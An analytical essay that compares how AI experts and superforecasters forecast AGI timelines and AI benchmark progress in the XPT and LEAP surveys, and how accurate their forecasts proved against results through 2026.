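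Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics wanted real examples of dangerous AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary replied that this difference might come from the positions themselves rather than from temperament. Skeptics can rely on precedent alone, since AI has never wiped out humanity, but anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to explain why the future will differ from the past, and that explanation will usually have several steps.

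Another commenter accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them. The commenter saw the failure to persuade smart people with good forecasting records as a strong sign that the argument was weak.

The reply about precedent explains why the concerned group argued as it did, but doesn't make its argument more likely to be right. The failure to persuade the skeptics is also weaker evidence against the argument than it looks. FRI had recruited them because they put the risk below 1% after months of discussion in the XPT, so the argument had already failed to move them. The concerned participants were just as selected, and their confidence is no better as evidence.

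The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). It is still unclear whether the concerned participants trust long arguments in general or only when the subject is AI. Finding out would require a similar study of another topic on which people disagree as strongly.

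## Do superforecasters still expect AI later than experts do?

On LEAP, the survey panel that FRI started in 2025, superforecasters no longer expect AI later than experts do. In spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AGI slightly earlier than the median expert. Superforecasters seem to have changed their forecasts more than experts have since 2022, although LEAP's experts are also a different kind of group from the XPT's. In November 2026, six months after LEAP's members gave their forecasts, a few forecasters outside the panel moved theirs to far earlier dates.

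### Who is on LEAP

FRI planned LEAP as a three-year survey with new questions every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it aims to record what experts and the public believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects, and why. About 60 superforecasters, whom FRI chose for their accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments, answer the same questions as the 339 experts. About 1,400 members of the public also answer them, and FRI weights their answers to represent the US population.

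Not everybody takes part in every LEAP wave. *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts still far outnumber the five AI specialists who answered the XPT's question about AGI, so one expert's change of mind can hardly affect LEAP's expert median.

LEAP requires less of participants than the XPT did and covers more ordinary subjects, such as medicine, energy and hiring, so it probably attracts more people with no special interest in existential risk. Unlike the XPT, it has no experts on nuclear weapons or pathogens.

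### Small differences in 2025

The fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the two groups gave similar forecasts on most questions, as they had in earlier waves. Where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. These are some of the median forecasts:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
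|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres at the end of 2030 | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts |
| Year by which three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 |
| Share of new hires at 15 top tech companies with up to a year's experience, 2040 | 7.8% | 10% |

The difference on data centres was not statistically significant. In the XPT, the two groups had been much further apart on spending and computing power.

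People with similar forecasts often had different reasons for them. Some thought high company valuations and the rush to build data centres were signs of a bubble. Others expected AI agents to let companies earn far more without hiring anyone. Opinions also varied a lot within each group. On a benchmark of hard programming problems, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of superforecasters expected it to solve at least 60%.

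### The AGI question

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about AGI in Wave 8 of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this agreement if it happens. FRI defined AGI as an affordable commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals, judged by human performance in 2025, at most of the work in every mainly non-physical occupation.

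FRI words the definition differently in a footnote to its summary, as a commercial system that exceeds the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Like the other wording, this one doesn't require a robot. Beating the best person is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out whole occupations.

Experts and superforecasters both put 80% on such agreement. FRI also published the experts' quartiles, 2039 and 2065, which show more of their curve than the 2050 median alone. The overall figures are the conditional ones multiplied by 80%:

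| By | Experts, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Experts, overall | Late tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 80% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The 40% probability that remains after 2065 is split evenly between AGI arriving by 2100 and AGI arriving later or never. The superforecasters' median year was 2047, so their overall probability of AGI reached about 40% three years before the experts' did.

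Multiplying medians this way is most accurate if the people who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, because the same person would then be in the middle on both questions. This seems plausible, but the published medians don't show whether it's true.

### Who moved?

We need a superforecaster figure for 2050 to compare the two groups with the 2022 forecasts. If their probability rises after 2047 at about the same rate as the experts', it reaches roughly 44% by 2050. The 2022 figures come from the Bostrom question and include all of the XPT's experts.

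| Group | Year of forecast | AGI by 2050 | Late tail after 2050 | Late tail after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 20.5% | 79.5% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | about 44% | about 56% | 20% |
| Experts | 2022 | 45.5% | 54.5% | 15% |
| Experts | 2026 | 40% | 60% | 20% |

Superforecasters more than doubled their probability of AGI by 2050, while the experts' probability fell a little. The superforecasters' probability that AGI would not arrive by 2100 changed much less, from 25% to 20%.

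The experts' probability may have fallen because the definition became stricter, since it would be strange for them to grow more skeptical during four years of rapid progress. An expensive laboratory system could meet Bostrom's definition, while LEAP's requires a fairly cheap commercial product that convinces most of a large panel. If the stricter definition lowers everyone's probability for 2050 by ten percentage points, then under the old one superforecasters would have moved from 20.5% to 54%, and experts from 45.5% to 50%. Superforecasters would have moved up 29 points more than experts, the same difference as without the adjustment.

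The change of experts is harder to correct for. In the XPT, AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports LEAP experts' answers to nearly the same question. The median expert said 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so even an expert who was certain of rapid progress would be slightly below the XPT specialists' figure. Experts may have become less worried since 2022, but the institute more likely recruited less worried people this time.

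If people who worry about AI also tend to expect it early, LEAP's experts would have given later dates than the XPT's experts even if both groups had been asked in 2022, and some of the original gap would have disappeared just because FRI asked a broader group. The superforecasters' shift is harder to explain this way, because FRI selected them by similar standards both times.

### The same people, nine months apart

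One LEAP question avoids both problems because FRI asked it to the same people twice, in summer 2025 and again in Wave 8. They forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch).

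| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which roughly halved the gap between them. In 2025, superforecasters most often considered "technology of the decade" the most likely level, but by 2026 it was "technology of the century". But 74% of the participants who answered both times stayed within one level of their original forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

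In the spring, experts gave an average probability of 35% that AI's impact would reach level 9 or higher by 2040, and superforecasters gave 31.5%. The experts' figure is surprising because level 9 would make AI as important as agriculture, yet they gave AGI a 20% probability by 2039. This may be partly because the impact figures are averages, which a few very high forecasts can raise, while the AGI figures come from medians. Some members may also think that AI could change society that much without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

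Superforecasters also expected AI to complete long software tasks sooner than experts did. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert, and finds the longest tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. FRI asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

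Both groups expected growth in task length to slow down, and experts expected the sharper slowdown. The longest tasks that AI could complete at this success rate took people 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and both groups expected this to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. From there, the length would have to double only about every 20 months to reach eight hours by the end of the year superforecasters named, and about every 39 months to do so by the end of the year experts named. These rates are rough because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

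### A chance of 23%, or 23% of the panel?

Some of LEAP's questions are about what panellists will say, not simply what will happen. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert's answer for that scenario was 23%, which FRI at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

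The share of a panel that a forecaster expects to call progress rapid can differ from the probability that the forecaster gives to rapid progress. Suppose Hana is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Ivan thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both would give 23% as the average share they expect, but only Ivan thinks rapid progress is possible.

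A reader pointed out the mistake in November 2025, and the blogger titotal published a longer explanation. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, FRI then corrected both its report and the post so that the 23% referred to the share of panellists.

The AGI results don't have this problem, because FRI asked for the probability that a majority would agree. But they still depend on the panel's opinion. Someone who expects a qualifying system in 2045 but thinks the panel would take five years to accept it should answer 2050. FRI planned for LEAP to last three years, so there may be no panel to ask by then.

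The two groups' answers could also be closer than their own opinions because both were guessing what the same panel would say. This probably isn't the main reason they agree, since in the XPT both groups had to guess the opinion of a single person, Bostrom, and still disagreed widely.

### Later waves

FRI ran Wave 9 from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and Wave 10 from 16 June to 7 July. Neither wave's summary includes a new AGI date.

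In Wave 9, superforecasters were somewhat more pessimistic than experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster put the chance of one by 2050 at 70%, and the median expert at 62%. Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. This is consistent with the XPT's result on extinction, because someone can think such an event likely and human extinction very unlikely.

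Wave 10 included forecasts of economic growth in a scenario of rapid AI progress, where AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert still expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. For developing economies, the median expert expected growth of about 6%, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 11%.

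LEAP's experts evidently thought that economic growth in 2050 was unlikely to exceed 15%, the threshold some surveys use for transformative AI, even if extremely capable AI existed in 2030. The question covered only 2050, so growth could exceed 15% in an earlier or later year. But the experts probably think transformative AI, defined this way, is much more likely to arrive late than AGI is.

### Much earlier dates in November 2026

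LEAP's members gave their AGI dates before METR published a report on the pace of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The AI Futures Project had reviewed its forecasts in August and moved its dates only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One forecast was for when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work with the best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

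Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. They now all thought that AI able to replace the best researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. LEAP's experts had given about a 40% chance that AGI, defined as a system that only has to beat good professionals, would arrive by 2050.

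The group reached its new dates in several ways. Projecting the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Projecting from people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The full model gave February 2027 when the group kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 estimate. Most of these dates rely on recent evidence from one company, so they aren't independent forecasts. The group also published quickly and warned of possible errors in its modelling.

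Sentinel, a group that forecasts wars and other world events as well as AI, also changed its dates. Earlier in 2026, five of its forecasters estimated when an AI would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Their medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, with 2031 in the middle. In November, the journalist John Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the group's date had moved to about 2028.

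Sentinel's five forecasters had a middle date of 2031, but one of them gave a 50% chance of arrival after 2050, and the latest 90th percentile in the group was "never". Sentinel also asked them to assume no catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and the AI Futures Project assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. LEAP's AGI question had no such condition, so its members could count a catastrophe or a slowdown as a reason for a late arrival. In LEAP's Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Restricting one release might not slow the whole field, but a forecast that assumes no slowdown leaves out some of the chance of a late arrival.

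Other people who follow AI closely were less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were reacting to things they should have noticed months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their research was going. He also advised planning for the possibility that superintelligence takes longer.

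Karthik Tadepalli (2026) writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that after publishing an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, he grew doubtful about what people were concluding from them. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, whereas people who expect superintelligence late usually doubt the step after that. They argue that AI will still need data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. METR's report doesn't address this objection. Tadepalli found it plausible but had not studied it enough to take a firm position.

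How much the report should lower a forecaster's probability of late arrival therefore depends on what they expect automated research to achieve. Suppose that Jun and Karin both raise their probability of a superhuman AI researcher by 2028 from 30% to 70%. If there is none by then, each gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If there is one, Jun gives 95%, because he thinks automated researchers would soon solve the remaining problems. Karin gives 60%, because she expects shortages of data in other areas.

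| | AGI by 2050, before | AGI by 2050, after | Late tail after 2050, before | Late tail after 2050, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun | 56.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% | 21.5% |
| Karin | 46% | 54% | 54% | 46% |

The same news halves Jun's probability that transformative AI arrives late but lowers Karin's by only eight percentage points. LEAP's experts and superforecasters could react just as differently, and we can't tell from their agreement in the spring which group would change its forecast more.

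## Which group has predicted AI progress better?

AI experts have forecast AI somewhat better than superforecasters so far, but both groups have usually expected it to improve more slowly than it did. Most of the evidence for the experts' lead comes from a few XPT questions. Across all subjects in that tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate. On LEAP, their forecasts have been so similar that their accuracy has barely differed.

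### The first XPT results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. They covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. FRI scored them in September 2025 and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

FRI compared accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely forecasters' scores vary. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the median forecaster and one at the 57th percentile. The difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

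But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. FRI thinks the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities, or about unlikely events that didn't happen. On AI, predicting no change would have failed badly. The best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, rose from about 50% in mid-2022 to almost 70% a year later.

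Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the difference between the groups. The evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule was weak, and they didn't beat trend extrapolation.

FRI also tested whether short-run accuracy was related to long-run views. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. The test measured accuracy across all subjects, not just AI, and it covered risks rather than the arrival date of AGI.

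### How surprising was AI?

FRI reports the probabilities that each group gave to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. The benchmarks include MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
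|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

For the benchmarks, participants gave a distribution of possible scores in 2024 rather than a probability for any particular score, so the percentages in the table are presumably the part of each distribution at or above the actual result. For example, the median AI expert expected a score of 80% on MATH and gave a 5% chance to anything above 95%. If the probability falls evenly between those two points, that implies a 20% chance of a score of at least 90%. For the Olympiad, participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, so the table shows the probability they gave to 2025 or earlier.

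A well-calibrated forecaster guesses too high on some questions and too low on others, so over many questions these probabilities should average about 50%. If the four questions were independent, such a forecaster would average 24.6% or less about once in 25 tries, and 9.7% or less about once in 1,000. They are not independent, because a single burst of progress could raise all four results. The experts may therefore just have been unlucky, but that is harder to believe of the superforecasters.

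The Olympiad question is also slightly unfair to people who expected slow progress. It resolved early only because AI won gold early. If AI had failed in 2025, the question would still be open, and people who had expected an early win would not have lost points yet. The three benchmark questions don't have this problem because they had a fixed date. On those alone, the experts still did better, with an average of 30% against 12% for superforecasters.

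The experts were also closer on the cost of the largest training runs. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* that the median expert expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $60 million, while the median superforecaster expected $35 million. Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Both groups greatly underestimated how fast spending would grow. Epoch's range was 34–91% a year, compared with about 6–20% for the experts and 6–11% for the superforecasters.

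### Do experts simply expect more of technology?

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake.

| In 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, millions of tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts expected 60 times as much carbon capture as there was, and the superforecasters expected 32 times as much. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' for climate technology but less accurate for AI.

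AI experts may have predicted AI progress better because they understood something about AI that superforecasters missed. Or experts in any technology may tend to be optimistic about it, and optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI. We have results from too few technologies to tell which explanation is right. If it's the second, the experts' lead on AI is little evidence of good judgment, and optimism could make their AGI forecasts too early, as it did the climate experts' hydrogen forecasts.

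### An earlier test with the same result

Forecasters had already underestimated progress on AI benchmarks before the XPT. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions through the forecasting platform Hypermind, a project he describes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Forecasters estimated the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. For 2022 they predicted 12.7% on MATH, but a single system, Minerva, raised the record from 7% to 50.3%.

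Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. He was slightly too high on MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly too low on MMLU, where it fell at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH that year but missed badly on MMLU again.

The XPT had not asked about 2023, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts for 2024 with newer ones from Metaculus. According to Metaculus, the chance that the result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile was 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU. The chance that it would exceed the AI experts' 95th percentile was 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. Steinhardt therefore ranked the experts above the superforecasters, and Metaculus and himself above both. FRI's later scores also put the experts above the superforecasters on AI.

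Some of the experts' advantage may have come from hearing about new results sooner. In the first stage of the XPT, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had missed that result, and that the experts may have done better simply because they knew about it. One XPT participant commented under Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score, months before OpenAI published it. Keeping up with the field is part of being an expert, but it helps much more in predicting next year's benchmark scores than in predicting when AGI will arrive.

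Experts don't always come out ahead, either. A year earlier, Steinhardt had the impression that they underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters did. He based this on casual conversations, and he suspects that experts try harder when they have to write down numbers and can win a little money.

In 2025 FRI asked biologists and professional forecasters when AI would match a top team of human virologists on a test. According to a press report quoted by Daily Planet, the median biologist said 2030 and the median forecaster said 2034. FRI then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched such a team. The forecasters again predicted a later date than the specialists, although these specialists were experts in biology rather than AI.

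### LEAP's forecasts against 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Todd, who had joined LEAP in August 2025, reviewed forecasts from the panel and elsewhere. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would advance, superforecasters and the public most of all. The table combines outcomes from his review with forecasts and outcomes that FRI published.

| Measure | LEAP's median forecast | What happened |
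|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Experts: 14% in 2026 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

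FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 23% of experts expected AI to score at least 90% by 2030. The other 77% underestimated the pace of progress by more than four years. The median member of the public expected a score of only 50% by 2030.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming, and its hard set was very small when LEAP's members answered. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems soon after the survey closed. That score of 33% matched the median expert's forecast for 2030. A commenter pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them, so AI as a whole had improved less than the jump in the best score suggests. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems.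 Both figures are far above the experts' 14%.

The task-length forecasts went out of date even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that three days before LEAP's spring 2026 survey closed, METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the record when the survey opened. That was still slightly below the median forecasts, but more than seven months of the year remained. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

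LEAP's forecasts about the use of AI at work are harder to judge. Todd says most people expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But FRI had told panellists that the starting point was 2%, and the economists who produced that estimate later revised it to about 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the same series, panellists underestimated the level of AI use at work but overestimated its growth, which was about 40% rather than the doubling they had expected.

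Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too slow. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and he had assumed that progress would fall partway back to its older, slower trend. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A score that goes from 2% to 4% in six months has doubled. If it keeps doubling every six months, it reaches 32% two years after it was at 2%, but somebody who expects it to gain two points every six months would predict 10%.

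LEAP gives only weak support to Todd's view that superforecasters did worst. In 2025 the panel's experts tended to expect slightly more progress than superforecasters, but in spring 2026 superforecasters gave the slightly higher forecast for task length. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters were also the most optimistic group on LEAP about when AI would beat their own score on FRI's forecasting benchmark, with a median of 2028. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it has an interest in their reputation, but even their forecast may have been too late. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has probably caught up with them already.

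### An apparent solution that doesn't count yet

In August and September 2025, FRI asked LEAP's members when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had since solved one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, and the two groups' medians for 2030 were 0.1 percentage points apart.

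According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, a year after the survey closed, though formal validation could take several years. Both groups had thought it unlikely that AI would solve one even by 2030.

LEAP's Wave 2 report describes the arguments on each side. People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and would need a year or 18 months. People with low forecasts mostly ignored this or distrusted statements from companies. They also argued that current models could not produce the deep new ideas a solution would need, and one quoted the Clay Institute's president, who thought AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. If the September 2026 solution is correct, it came about two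 months after the latest date Hassabis had suggested, and from OpenAI rather than Google DeepMind.

However, LEAP's question follows the Clay Institute's rules. A solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Even if the solution from September 2026 is correct, it can't count before September 2028, so people who gave low probabilities for 2027 will get good scores either way.

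Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed the two-year rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that it let him put the chance for 2027 at only 2%. His later forecasts, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, depended most on how seriously he took Hassabis.

If the Clay Institute recognises the solution by 2030, Mayland's Brier score for that date will be 0.72, compared with about 1.27 for both groups' medians (lower is better). But recognition could take longer. The institute awarded the prize for the one earlier solution more than seven years after its publication. With a similar delay, recognition would not come until 2033, and the people who gave low probabilities for 2030 would score better than Mayland, even though he would have judged AI's mathematical ability better.

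The rules can't be the whole reason other people's forecasts for 2030 were so low, though Mayland thought they might explain it. Anyone who had applied the two-year rule would have put the chance for 2027 near zero, but the median expert said 10%.

### How did people who expected AI soon do?

Both of LEAP's groups underestimated AI progress, so a survey of people who follow AI more closely is a useful comparison. The 2025 AI Digest survey asked 421 people to predict AI progress by the end of that year. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the respondents as mostly junior people with some experience in AI. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

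| Benchmark | Record near the start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 20 points too low for Cybench and 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified. They were more accurate than LEAP's, but they looked only a year ahead, and much of the progress on FrontierMath happened just before or while forecasters were answering, when OpenAI's o3 model raised the top score from 2% to 24%.

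They did much worse on revenue. The median forecast for the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. The survey had given people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The corrected figure was $6.4 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold from there in a year. The more optimistic forecasters might have tripled the corrected figure, but that would have given only $19.2 billion.

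People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to be decades away. Fast progress on benchmarks is therefore much weaker evidence against this view than against the view that AI would stall.

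The best-known forecast of very fast AI progress has turned out somewhat too fast. "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI fully automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that AI and the AI industry had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75%, a pace at which something the scenario places three years away would take four.

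The individual results varied a lot. OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, six months after the scenario was published rather than the predicted two. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether one uses the group's model or a graph that the group had drawn incorrectly.

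The forecasters graded their own work, and the scenario's boldest predictions are for 2027. But an error of 25–35% in the pace of progress is small compared with LEAP's error on FrontierMath. LEAP's median expert expected AI to take more than five years to reach 75%, and it passed that score in about one year. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were also only a little too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

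### Where slower forecasts have held up

Forecasts of slow progress have been most accurate about the wider economy. Most forecasters thought AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. This matters because some surveys define transformative AI by economic growth. However, it does not show whether superforecasters or experts predicted better, because few people in either group expected large effects this early. The effects could also still grow, since new technologies often take decades to raise productivity.

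Public concern has also grown more slowly than AI Digest's forecasters expected. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Some older forecasts did not underestimate AI progress overall. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but showed no general bias across all the questions about AI. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing high school essays to folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after ChatGPT's release, judged their forecasts about right on the whole. Benchmarks measure what AI developers are working hardest to improve, so a record based mostly on benchmarks probably makes forecasts of slow progress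 look less accurate than a broader set of questions would.

Self-driving cars will soon provide another test outside the laboratory. LEAP's median expert expected them to account for 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. Mayland predicted 2.2%, because companies have to build the cars and win approval city by city, however good the software gets.

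## Which group's probability of late AI should planners use?

Experts have been slightly better than superforecasters at forecasting AI, which is a reason to give their dates more weight, but not a strong one, because neither group has a record of forecasting AI decades ahead. The choice between them also matters less than it did in 2022. LEAP's experts now put about 60% of their probability for AGI after 2050, and its superforecasters put about 56% there. A planner's decision is more likely to depend on how far to believe people who expect transformative AI before 2030, because they leave far less probability for the years after 2050.

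### The case for the experts

The argument for experts has two premises:

- Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to what AI has done since 2022.
- People who forecast AI better over a few years will probably also forecast it better over decades.

The experts' AI forecasts were more accurate in the XPT, though perhaps partly because they heard about new results sooner. Both groups expected AI to improve too slowly, so transformative AI may arrive earlier than either group predicts, and a planner who wants to learn from these errors shouldn't necessarily settle on the experts' dates.

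It is much harder to check whether a group's short-run lead in accuracy lasts over longer periods. Open Philanthropy points out that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if, say, a government agency no longer reliably measures the quantity being forecast.

### Does a lead last for decades?

World politics provides one of the few real tests of whether specialists make better long-range forecasts than generalists. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked both groups for the probabilities of events up to 25 years away, and he couldn't score the last answers until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would openly become nuclear powers, but not at predicting which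 borders would change.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives the scores as AUC, or area under the curve. For nuclear weapons, this is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that became a nuclear power than to a randomly chosen country that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, and the specialists' lead grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. Borders were harder to forecast, with a score of only 0.86 even at five years.

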